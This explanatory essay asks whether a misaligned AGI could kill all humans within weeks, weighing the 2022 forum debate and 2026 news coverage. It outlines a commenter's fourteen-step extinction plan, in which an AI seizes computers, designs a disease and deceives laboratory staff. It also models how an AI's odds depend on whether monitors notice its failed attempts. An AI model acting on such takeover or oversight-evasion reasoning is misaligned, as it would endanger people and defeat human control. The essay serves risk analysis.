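# Could a misaligned AGI kill all humans within weeks? The many-steps argument and the case for a slow take-off

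## The claim, its origin and the words it uses

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that the first powerful AI system with the wrong goals would kill every human being, too quickly for anyone to respond. In the quickest versions of this view, it would take days or weeks. Critics agree that such a system would be dangerous but doubt the speed. They argue that any plan to kill eight billion people has many steps, that each step can fail, and that an AI clever enough to be a threat would notice this and wait. Much of this debate took place in 2022 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Television news covered the question in September 2026, after one researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning and a colleague who stayed put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%.

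### The basic terms

An *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. A single AGI could draft a contract, repair a database and plan a chemistry experiment, each as well as a competent professional. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a list of arguments on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and abstract mathematics, although evolution never selected for either.

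A *superintelligence* is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. It might settle before lunch a problem in physics that has occupied a university department for a decade. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a statement of the case from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), include economic and military ability in their definition as well as scientific ability. People often slide from AGI to superintelligence without remark, and in this dispute the slide matters. An AI that matches a good chemist can do what good chemists do, and no chemist has ever been in a position to kill everyone. (Many thousands of copies working day and night might be another matter.)

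*Alignment* is the work of getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. A system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. For example, a company might train a system to raise its reported profits, and the system might learn to falsify the accounts. It could do this without malice, and the argument for extinction does not require malice either. That argument relies on two older ideas. *Orthogonality* is the idea that a system can combine a high level of intelligence with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather power and to avoid being switched off.

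*Take-off* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if a laboratory's system matches its engineers in March and outperforms every scientist by May, and slow if the same transition takes ten years.

In a *takeover*, an AI system or a group of them gains control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anybody dies. An AI that ran a country's army, banks and power stations, and that no one could remove, would have taken over that country even if it had harmed no one. *Extinction* is the death of every human. A plague that killed everyone except the inhabitants of one island would not meet that definition. The popular word "doom" does not distinguish between takeover and extinction. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Axios found that some people use it for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control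 over society.

### The claim and its denial in 2022

The best-known strong statement of the claim is *AGI Ruin*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), a co-founder of MIRI, lists reasons why he expects AI to kill everyone. He means literal extinction, since he would count any survivors as success. He would gladly accept a powerful and useful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

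Yudkowsky's argument for speed begins with AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He concludes that AGI will not be limited by human ability or the human pace of learning. Go has fixed rules and practising it takes only computing time, so the example is weaker evidence about chemistry or war than about games. He then claims that a system with enough "cognitive power", given even a modest way of influencing the world, would have no difficulty building overwhelming capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. He illustrates this with nanotechnology, describing self-copying machines too small to see that spread around the planet, hide in human bodies and strike on a timer. He offers this as a lower bound on what such a mind could do, and says that losing a conflict with it would look at least as deadly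 as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second".

He adds that engineers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". They normally learn from failures, but they can't if the first failure at a dangerous level of capability kills everyone.

*AGI Ruin* contains no timetable. *Contra EY*, a reply posted on LessWrong within days, pointed out that Yudkowsky only implies a rapid end. His claim also doesn't cover every AGI in the sense defined above, but only systems with "sufficiently high" powers, meaning well beyond those of a skilled human. The conclusion that the first AGI would kill everyone within weeks therefore requires a further assumption of a fast take-off, which people close to Yudkowsky do make. Bensinger and colleagues consider it likely that human-level generality leads quickly to superintelligence, and *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* predicts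 that AGI will vastly outperform human intelligence immediately or very soon after.

*Why I don't believe in doom*, a question-and-answer post published on LessWrong the same year, disputes the belief that the first AGI means doom within days, weeks or months. The post describes this belief as common on the forum. Its writer can think of plans to kill humans, but none that would kill all of them in a short time, and argues that an AGI would see how many parts of such a plan could go wrong and might wait for years.

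This denial is narrower than the title suggests. In *We will be around in 30 years*, an earlier post that appears to be by the same writer, the sceptic accepts orthogonality and instrumental convergence, expects AGI soon, expects it to be extremely powerful, and thinks it might kill large numbers of people. The post rejects only the claim that, within ten to twenty years, a single AGI will kill all humans before anyone can respond. One commenter on the later post suggested that it needed a different title, since most of its argument is about how long doom would take. Yet when another reader pressed for a number, the sceptic put the probability that AGI arrives and doom does not happen at 99.9%. Arguing that AGI would need years cannot justify such a high figure without some reason to think that people would use those years well.

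The view that an AGI could kill everyone within weeks had real defenders in 2022, although Yudkowsky, its most famous proponent, never committed himself to a number of weeks. One commenter disputed that an AGI would need months to build a nanotechnology factory. Another answered the sceptic with a fourteen-step plan and gave times for most of the steps, which add up to two or three weeks. In the same threads, one commenter had never seen anybody argue that an AGI would kill everyone within months of starting to improve itself, and another insisted that nobody, Yudkowsky included, thinks humanity ends as soon as an AGI exists.

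### Three lengths of time

People in this dispute use "within weeks" to describe different periods. Some mean the take-off, from AGI to superintelligence. Some mean the preparation, from an AI's first hidden move against humanity to when it is ready to strike. Others mean the attack, from the first open act of violence to the last death.

Suppose a system reaches human level in 2030 and takes three years to become superintelligent. It then spends six years preparing an attack in ways that look like ordinary business. One night in 2039 it attacks, and four days later everyone is dead. To the people living through it, the end of the world took less than a week, but nine years had passed since the first AGI. At any point before the attack, somebody might have discovered the preparations, switched the system off or built a rival to it, but once the attack began people could have done very little.

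The three periods could overlap rather than run end to end as they do here, since a system could begin preparing before its take-off was over. Which of them must be short depends on the claim. The first AGI could kill everyone within weeks of its creation only if take-off, preparation and attack were all short. For humanity to die without warning, only the attack has to be short, provided the preparation stays hidden. Proof that preparation must take years would therefore refute the first claim but not the second.

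Seen this way, the two 2022 posts disagree less than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky's "same second" describes how long the attack takes. In his scenario, the machines have already copied themselves, spread through the atmosphere and hidden before the timer runs out, and he does not say how long that takes. The sceptic's AGI bides its time for years, but this lengthens the preparation rather than the attack, so the two could both be right.

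The two sides disagree about how hard the preparation would be, and their estimates from 2022 range from weeks to decades. The commenter with the fourteen steps allowed two or three weeks for everything up to and including the release of a weapon, but gave no estimate for the last steps, in which the AI kills the survivors. *Contra EY* predicts at least thirty years before an AGI could comfortably rely on robots instead of people for its supplies. The commenter guessed a time for each step, while *Contra EY* bases its figure on the history of human inventions, such as the 27 years between the Wright brothers' first efforts and the mass manufacture of aeroplanes. That history is at least some evidence, but it is about humans, and the two sides dispute whether an AGI would be held to a human pace in the laboratory and the factory.

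### Why the question returned in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him within a day. Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

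Warnings of this sort were not new, but the audience was. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, counted over 150 million views of Coxon's post two days after he wrote it. She thought that events of the summer had prepared the ground. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and the public had a concrete case of AI going out of control. She also complained that Coxon offered no documents and no specific examples that regulators could act on. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the messaging might be marketing, with both companies about to sell shares to the public, as the International Business Times reported in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI...*

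Both men were talking about AI more capable than that of 2026. Hubinger said in a follow-up that the risk from current models is "low" and that he worries about superintelligence that arises from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Coxon told CNN that there was no risk of extinction at present because the models are not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity to that degree, according to the International Business Times article *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us All by 2030*. Axios noted that the 2026 International AI Safety Report also found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control.

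Neither of them claimed that the killing would take weeks. "By the end of the decade" and "within the next decade" are deadlines counted from 2026, and they are compatible with an attack that lasts an afternoon or one that lasts years. Hubinger's figure therefore doesn't support the "same second" picture.

This autumn's arguments have mostly been about take-off and takeover. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) marked the first anniversary of the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. It reviewed the year's incidents, and Yudkowsky and Soares still defend the book's claim. In November Coxon joined a protest outside Anthropic's offices on the company's first day on the stock market. He told the news agency AFP that self-improvement could compress decades of AI research into months and lead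 to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027 (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, The Standard, 2026). His forecast of a fast take-off leaves open what the systems would do afterwards or how long they would need.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and now a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures the same month. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and warned that a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. This estimate is far higher than Hubinger's 10%, but it is for a different event, since people can survive a takeover.

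Scepticism has grown too. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal essay by two writers who have spent much of their careers on environmental predictions of catastrophe, accepts that governments and criminals can do terrible damage with AI tools. But it finds little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, and it asks anyone who forecasts a catastrophe to set out the path to it, so that others can check the assumptions and the mathematics.

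## The argument that any such plan needs many steps

The sceptic wrote the 2022 post as a series of questions and answers, so the argument comes in pieces. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. To succeed, an AGI would have to kill every human, in a short time, with almost no margin for error or risk of retaliation.
2. Every plan for doing this has many parts, and each part can go wrong.
3. Nobody has produced a convincing plan, which suggests that workable plans are hard to find or don't exist.
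4. An AGI clever enough to attempt such a plan would see the same difficulties.
5. An AGI that wants to survive would therefore hold back, or wait, perhaps for years.

If all five are true, the first AGI will not kill everyone within days, weeks or months.

*Why I don't believe in doom* treats this as a question of probability. The sceptic concedes that nobody can prove a quick plan impossible, but says nobody can prove one possible either. When the post's imaginary opponent proposes a brain like Einstein's that runs a thousand times faster and never tires, the sceptic answers that even this brain might find no plan that satisfies the first premise.

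The first premise, that an AGI has no margin for error, holds only if people can switch it off after a failed attempt. One commenter thought that an AGI could hack enough computers within hours to make that impossible. It could then try all its plans at once, whether or not anybody noticed, and would need only one to work.

Another commenter disputed the condition in the fifth premise, denying that an AGI would value its own survival by default. The sceptic has a good answer, because instrumental convergence gives a system with almost any goal a reason to stay switched on. *Contra EY* describes an exception, an AGI that wants only to kill all humans and doesn't mind being destroyed with them. Even that AGI would have some reason for caution, since a failed attack might end its chance of killing everyone.

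### A plan in fourteen steps

The commenter who replied with a fourteen-step plan agreed that almost any plan can go wrong. The useful question, on this view, is how likely it is to go wrong, and the plan to ask about is the one an AGI would make, which should be better than anything a forum reader can write. The fourteen steps fall into a few stages:

| Stage | Time the commenter allowed |
|---|---|
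| Gain computers and money, then design a weapon (a disease) | 1 day |
| Get help from robots and deceived humans, and produce the weapon | About a week |
| Send the weapon around the world | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Attack | About an hour |
| Rebuild with what is left in the empty cities, and deal with the survivors | No estimate |

The commenter expected the first attack to kill more than 90% of humanity. Up to 800 million people could therefore still be alive at the end of the timetable.

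Other readers looked for weak stages. One pointed out that, in the first stage, the world's computing power is already in use, so its owners would notice if an AGI diverted a large share of it. The AGI would also have to avoid setting off alarms it didn't know about. This stage looks easier today than it did in 2022. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI agents working together might be able to take over the internet within months by hijacking computers and linking them into a botnet, causing billions of dollars in damage. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, which reported the warning, added that some experts find it far-fetched because the internet is so divided.

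The design of the weapon drew the harshest response. One reader put the chance of failure at 99.999% and called the one-day estimate "magical thinking". The reader argued that humans can't design such a disease without rounds of real tests, and that simulating it instead would probably take far more computing power than an AGI could steal. No calculation supports the 99.999% figure, and the science has advanced since then. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, mentions in his CNA commentary *How would AI kill all humans?* that researchers at Stanford University announced in August 2026 that they had made 16 new viruses with the help of an AI model. But people ran that experiment, and making a new virus is far from making one that kills nearly everybody.

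The same reader thought that even a very clever AGI could not trick laboratory staff into making the weapon, because they would notice what they were making, especially after the AGI had alarmed everyone by seizing the world's computers. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026), a CNN story that Scripps News also ran, reports the opposite guess from Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of AI. People already ask AI models which experiments to run, and Larsen finds it easy to imagine a much smarter model tricking one of them. Neither guess is based on a test. But the reader's remark about alarm shows that trouble at one step changes the odds at the others, which a list of steps hides.

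Even readers who did not object to the earlier stages had doubts about the last one. Many survivors would probably be naturally immune, so the second attack would need a different weapon. Several commenters also thought that the AGI would lose its electricity as people died.

The sceptic read the plan, called it unlikely and declined to go through it point by point. The sceptic's reasons were that it was complex, that the AGI would have to carry it out without raising any alarm, and that the commenter could always answer that an AGI would do it better. The last reason is a fair prediction of how the conversation would have gone, and it also explains why the exchange settled so little. Readers found faults in the plan, as we would expect if the second premise is true, but the commenter had offered it only as a rough version that an AGI would improve with fallbacks and redundancies. Refusing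 to examine the one detailed plan on offer also weakens the sceptic's claim that people can't come up with real ones.

### Whether the lack of a known plan is evidence

The sceptic defends the third premise with the slogan "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". This is logically correct. If a workable plan would sometimes have become known, the fact that none has makes it at least slightly less likely that one exists. How much less likely depends on how often such a plan would have become known.

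Suppose that before looking at the evidence you think it 50% likely that a workable plan exists. Suppose also that, if one does exist, there is a 30% chance that somebody would have found and published it by now. Now picture 100 possible worlds. A workable plan exists in 50 of them, and in 15 of those 50 somebody has published it, which leaves 35 silent worlds. In the other 50 worlds there is no plan to publish, so all 50 are silent. You know that you live in one of the 85 silent worlds, and a workable plan exists in 35 of them:

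0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35 / 0.85 ≈ 41%

The lack of publication lowers the figure from 50% to 41%. The table gives the result for other starting points and chances of publication, and the inputs are invented in both cases.

| Starting probability that a workable plan exists | After silence, if the chance of publication was 30% | If it was 80% | If it was 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 0.1% |
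| 50% | 41% | 17% | 1% |
| 90% | 86% | 64% | 8% |

The sceptic put the probability of doom after AGI at 0.1%. Starting from even odds, the lack of a published plan could lower the probability that far only if there was about a 99.9% chance that someone would have published a workable plan if one existed. Otherwise, the sceptic's remaining premises would have to justify the rest of the reduction.

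The chance that a workable plan would be published may be low, for two reasons. First, somebody has to think of the plan, which may depend on science that doesn't exist yet. Nobody in 1900 could have written a workable plan for destroying a city with a single bomb, but by the end of 1945 two cities had been destroyed that way. Second, somebody has to be willing to publish it. Under an earlier post, the sceptic refused to discuss how nanobots might or might not kill everyone, saying that the details could be dangerous to share. If people who doubt the danger keep such details to themselves, people who believe in it presumably do too, which makes the lack of a published plan weaker evidence that none exists.

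A deliberate search for a plan should count as stronger evidence than the silence of people who weren't looking. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, carried out such a search, described in Scientific American (2025). They put aside their doubts about AI and tried to work out in detail how it could cause human extinction, not just the collapse of society. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. If such a search had an 80% chance of finding a workable plan when one existed, finding nothing would lower the probability that one exists from 50% to 17%. The actual result was less clear, because the team concluded, according to Scientific American, that extinction would be very hard for AI to cause but not entirely out of the question. The search also covered only three threats that people already know about, so it provides little evidence about methods that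 nobody has imagined.

People have published plans, but the critics don't find them convincing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, says he has never seen anyone explain with nuance how a superintelligence with a motive would annihilate the whole species. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he calls the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares the best attempt he knows, but finds its account of the killing weak. Coxon has admitted on X that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", as Gulf News reported.

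The darker ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025, is one of the best-known published scenarios, and it also fits the sceptic's fifth premise rather well. In that ending, as quoted by Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligence waits until people believe that it is aligned, spends about three months building factories around them, and then kills most of them within hours. *AI 2027* is meant to show that AI could kill everyone, and it evidently assumes that the AI would wait first.

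The failure to convince the sceptic is weak evidence against the danger, because the sceptic demands so much of a plan. In the post, the imaginary opponent asks what evidence would change the sceptic's mind, and the sceptic answers that nobody can tell the two futures apart in advance. When a reader pressed the point in the comments, the sceptic allowed that a plan would do it, provided that it was "bulletproof". An AGI might settle for a plan with a 70% chance of success that the sceptic would reject as too risky to count. Anyone who did have a bulletproof plan would also have strong reasons not to publish it.

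### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

People who expect AI to kill everyone have a standard reply when asked how it would do so. A beginner playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can be nearly certain that she will lose. Similarly, they argue, we can foresee that a superintelligence would defeat us without knowing how. A reader of one of the sceptic's posts made a similar point without the chess analogy, objecting to treating a task as impossible until somebody describes how to do it.

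The reply is right that a forecast doesn't always need a mechanism. But the chess forecast is safe because of what the beginner knows about chess. The rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and they start with equal forces. Stockfish also has a long record of beating players much better than she is. Nobody has seen a superintelligence fight humanity, and we have no list of what physics, biology and the electricity grid would allow it to do.

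The sceptic has a game analogy too, taken from Go, in which the weaker player may place extra stones on the board before play begins. The sceptic claims that if AlphaZero received a handicap of 20 stones, it would beat even an opponent with unlimited computing power. Similarly, a chess engine that starts with only its king and pawns will lose to a competent club player, however deeply it calculates. Humanity begins with eight billion people, the power stations and all the armies, while an AGI begins as software on somebody else's machines. Both analogies show that the outcome depends on the size of the handicap as well as the difference in skill. Neither analogy measures how large humanity's head start is.

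History offers something closer to a real record of wins. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, an essay on how AI might disempower humanity, points out that the conquistadors defeated the Aztecs through ordinary attacks and sieges, helped by better weapons and resistance to disease. It also estimates that humans have killed 80% of all chimpanzees in about a century, mainly through habitat destruction, poaching and disease, even though killing chimpanzees is illegal. These cases support the idea that the weaker side can lose without the stronger side making any single brilliant move. They give much less support to the claim that an AGI could kill everyone within weeks, since some chimpanzees are still alive after a century and the Aztecs lost their empire without dying out. The Spanish and the Aztecs were also the same species, so the Spanish victory is evidence about weapons and disease more than about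 intelligence.

### How much detail a warning needs

In its September 2026 story, CNN brought the same dispute to a general audience. It asked how software would kill 8.3 billion people, and compared the forecast with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years. A journalist can check whether Musk's company has a vehicle that could go to Mars, a lander or a base. It is less clear what she should check to assess the forecast about AI.

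Soares thinks the details don't matter, because an AI that learns to improve itself without human help would come up with methods no human can imagine. He told CNN that he worries about an AI that can start "from almost nothing" and end up with its own weapons or something more advanced, not about one that steals our nuclear weapons.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, called this kind of appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He thinks it is acceptable in casual conversation or perhaps in a debate, but he said that laws and regulations need a chain of physical evidence and consequences that somebody can measure. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, went further. Scientific claims have to be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation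 would show them to be wrong. Otherwise, she said, they come to resemble religious arguments.

Soares's position follows if one grants him the system he describes, because almost any list of obstacles looks weak against a system that can build an arsenal from nearly nothing. But the many-steps argument disputes both that such a system will exist and that the physical world would let it work that way. Soares's answer also doesn't apply to the first AGI, which may be no better at chemistry than a good chemist.

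Khlaaf's demand is hard to apply to the claim that a future superintelligence would kill everyone, because no experiment can test that claim and each year in which nothing happens is compatible with it. The claims it rests on are easier to test. People can measure how long a job an AI agent can finish alone, whether AI systems speed up AI research, and how often they disobey their instructions. The RAND team met the demand in another way. As Scientific American explained, it began with a hypothesis that its own work could refute, and refuting it would have meant that AI might pose a real risk of extinction. The sceptics of 2022 should have been more precise too. One reader complained that "it might be impossible" was too vague a claim to discuss.

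Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, traces the vagueness to how the hazard is described. He uses a standard formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is. In discussions of extinction, the exposure is clear enough, since it is every human life from some date onward. But the hazard is just "AI", a word he considers far too imprecise for such a serious subject.

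Walsh makes the same complaint. His commentary ranks five scenarios from vaguest to most precise, and he calls the vaguest "We'll never know". On this view, we would have to be superintelligent to predict what a superintelligence would do, and he compares this to asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. He finds the reasoning an annoying catch-22 because it is impossible to argue against a method no one can describe.

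The dog in Walsh's comparison can't imagine nuclear war, but that is no evidence either that nuclear war is impossible or that one is coming. In the calculation above, this is the case where the chance of publication is zero, so the lack of a published plan leaves the starting probability unchanged. Anyone who defends "We'll never know" therefore needs a separate argument for a high probability.

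Walsh also argues that his list runs from the least probable scenario to the most probable, but he is wrong if he means that vagueness makes a scenario unlikely. Somebody is more likely to burgle a house on your street this year than to burgle number 12 through the kitchen window. His argument in CNA is stronger. There he says that the scenario in which an AI turns the planet into paperclips confuses intelligence with power. Paperclip factories would need planning permission, and opponents would go to court or stand in front of the bulldozers. An AI that worked in secret could avoid the protesters, but it would still need materials and equipment that other people control. Xing told CNN that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available on the internet, yet such weapons are not everywhere because governments police the supply chains. So far, however, those controls have been used only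 against people.

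## Multiplying the chances of the steps

The many-steps argument relies on the fact that a plan can be improbable even if the AI would probably get past each obstacle in it. Choosing the probabilities for the steps is harder than multiplying them, and modest changes to them can make a very unlikely plan likely.

### The chain rule

The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given that the first has happened, and so on. Mathematicians call this the *chain rule*:

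P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Every term after the first is a *conditional probability*, the chance of one event given that certain others have happened. In the fourteen-step plan, A might be that the AI obtains enough computing power, B that it designs a weapon, and C that it gets people to produce it. The last term is then the chance that an AI could trick a laboratory's staff, given that it has already seized the computers and designed the weapon. Such an AI is probably good at other things too, so its chance of success is probably higher than that of just any AI.

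With fourteen steps there are fourteen terms to multiply. If they are all equal, the results are as follows.

| Chance of each step, given the steps before it | Chance of completing all fourteen |
|---|---|
| 99% | 87% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 80% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.006% |

The sceptic's case is most persuasive in the third row. Most people would accept an 80% chance of success in an ordinary project, but an AI that must succeed at fourteen steps in a row with those odds will fail about 24 times out of 25. In the first row, the AI almost never fails at any step, so it will usually complete the plan. Researchers have measured how reliably today's AI agents complete long tasks, but nobody has measured a superintelligence carrying out a plan like this one, so the choice between the rows is mostly a guess.

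### When one cause affects every step

The table assumes that we know how capable the AI is. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be brilliant, with a 99% chance at every step, or mediocre, with a 50% chance at every step. The average chance of a step is then 74.5%, and multiplying that average over fourteen steps gives 1.6%.

That answer is wrong, because no AI in the example has a 74.5% chance of anything. The brilliant one completes the plan 87% of the time and the mediocre one practically never does:

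0.5 × 0.99^14 + 0.5 × 0.5^14 ≈ 43%

The chain rule also gives 43% when applied correctly. An AI that completes the first step is more likely to be the brilliant one, so the chance of the second step, given the first, is 83% rather than 74.5%. The chance of the third, given the first two, is 89%. By the tenth step it is 99%, because a mediocre AI would almost never get that far.

The steps might share causes besides the AI's ability. For example, if nobody is monitoring the AI, all the early steps become easier. Dependence between steps can also work against the AI. Killing most people would warn the rest and might cut off the AI's electricity, so anyone who ignored these effects would overestimate the AI's chance of completing the final stage.

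### Failures that nobody notices

The calculation so far assumes that one failed step ends the whole plan, which is rarely true of real projects. A burglar who finds the front door locked tries the back door, and gives up only if he thinks someone has noticed him.

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt at a step succeeds, and let *d* be the chance that somebody notices a failed attempt and stops the AI for good. If nobody notices, the AI tries again with the same chances as before. Call its chance of eventually completing the step *s*. It can succeed at once, with chance *p*, or it can fail unnoticed, with chance (1 − p)(1 − d), and be back where it started:

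s = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)s, and therefore s = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.8 and d = 0.1, for instance, the chance of completing a step rises from 80% to almost 98%. The next table gives the chance of completing all fourteen steps.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Every failure noticed (d = 1) | Half of failures noticed (d = 0.5) | One failure in ten noticed (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23% | 47% | 86% |
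| 80% | 4% | 19% | 71% |
| 50% | 0.006% | 0.3% | 26% |

The AI in the middle row is equally skilled in all three columns, yet its chance of killing everyone varies from 4% to 71% depending on how closely people watch. An AI that fails half the time but usually escapes notice (26%) does slightly better than one that succeeds nine times in ten under perfect surveillance (23%). The many-steps argument therefore rests at least as much on human vigilance as on the difficulty of the steps. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) includes a "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument" among three common arguments against the existential risk perspective. "Checkpoints" is a good word for what the sceptic needs, because a step protects us much better if somebody is watching when the AI fails at it.

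The formula overstates the AI's chances in some ways. If a step is physically impossible, the AI will fail at it every time, and repeating it only adds chances of discovery. People may also grow more suspicious with each odd event, which would raise *d*. But the formula also assumes that anyone who notices a failure will understand it and be able to act, which understates the AI's chances.

Retries could make up for an AI's lack of skill, but they also take time. If an AI succeeds at only one attempt in ten, and people notice only one failure in a hundred, it completes the fourteen steps about 30% of the time. But it needs about nine attempts per step, so if each attempt takes a week, a completed plan takes around two and a half years, far longer than the weeks claimed.

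### Having more than one plan

The sceptic's argument is about any plan, but an AI may have several. If it has 20 plans, each with a 5% chance of success, and they are independent of one another, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Even if each plan is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one succeeds could be high enough to worry about.

The weak point is the assumption that the steps, or the plans, are independent. Suppose that every plan needs a way to make physical goods secretly, and that there is only a 10% chance that this is possible at all. If it is possible, each plan works half the time, so each still has a 5% chance overall. But in 90% of cases all 20 plans fail together, so the chance that at least one works is only about 10%. Similarly, if the 14 steps share a cause, they are more likely to all succeed than simple multiplication suggests.

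A failed plan may also alert people to the danger. If the AI tries its plans one after another, and each failure carries a 10% chance that people discover it and shut it down, the 64% chance of success falls to 33%. If the chance of discovery is 50%, it falls to 10%. The AI could avoid this by trying all its plans at once, as the commenter imagined, because people would discover them too late. But a shared obstacle could still block every plan, and the plans might interfere with one another.

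Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach a similar conclusion without using numbers in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They write that blocking an essential step makes that one route to catastrophe less likely, but that nobody should make claims about the overall risk before examining the alternative routes and the weaknesses that routes share. They decline to estimate a probability of extinction.

### Nate Silver and the six stages

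Six years before the sceptic wrote, Yudkowsky had warned against arguments that multiply the chances of many steps. In August 2015 Nate Silver, an American statistician known for his election forecasts, published an article called "Trump's Six Stages of Doom". He gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Arbital's encyclopedia-style entry *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages as the "free-for-all", "heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "winnowing", "delegate accumulation" and the "endgame". Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance of getting through each, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

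By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. If each of the last two was still a coin toss, his chance should have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post from that month, used the gap to illustrate a general mistake. People list the stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability, multiply, and get a misleadingly small number. He thought that they go wrong in three ways:

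- They multiply unconditional chances. Silver had probably pictured the Trump of August 2015 collecting delegates the following spring, and not a Trump who had already won four rounds. Even people who know that they should use conditional chances find it hard to imagine being as surprised as they would be by then.
- They overlook alternatives, so that a stage on the list may not be necessary. Yudkowsky did not think that this had mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, which was the supposed sixth stage.
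- They prefer middling probabilities. Few people like to say 98%, so anyone who adds enough stages can drive the answer towards zero, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more.

The first mistake is the same as in the example of the brilliant and the mediocre AI. Trump's appeal to Republican voters helped him at every stage, and each victory was evidence of that appeal.

The Trump case is rather weak evidence against the method, though. Yudkowsky admitted that it was too late to register his disagreement in advance, and a forecaster who gives many things a 2% chance should expect one in fifty of them to happen. The comparison with the prediction markets is stronger evidence than Trump's victory, but it isn't quite fair either. By March the traders knew that Trump had passed four stages, and they had also seen how he passed them and how his rivals were doing.

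Silver himself mainly blamed the fact that his early odds did not come from a statistical model. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver and his team had turned "subjective odds" into percentages, which made them look more precise than they were. Silver conceded that the forecasts had been overconfident, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, but he also warned that a single event is a poor test of a probability and that hindsight misleads. Four years before his Trump forecasts, he had criticised experts for dismissing another outsider, Herman Cain, too confidently, and he thought he had made much the same mistake with Trump.

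Silver also did not keep every stage at 50%. Morris reports that Silver gave Trump a 12 or 13% chance in early January 2016. If Trump had passed the first two stages by then, four more at 50% each would have left him with 6%, so Silver must have already raised his estimate for the remaining stages, although not by enough.

Silver later suggested that 10 to 12% would have been a better starting figure. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, suspected that Silver had chosen a figure high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to be credible, and doubted that anyone would be reading about a revision if Trump had lost. Wang's own forecast had used only the polls, which had favoured Trump for a long time. His success suggests that Silver's main fault was to neglect good data, but forecasters of superintelligence have no data comparable to polls.

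### In defence of multiplying

In his post, Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that *cryonics* would work for him. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed about 30 things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy.

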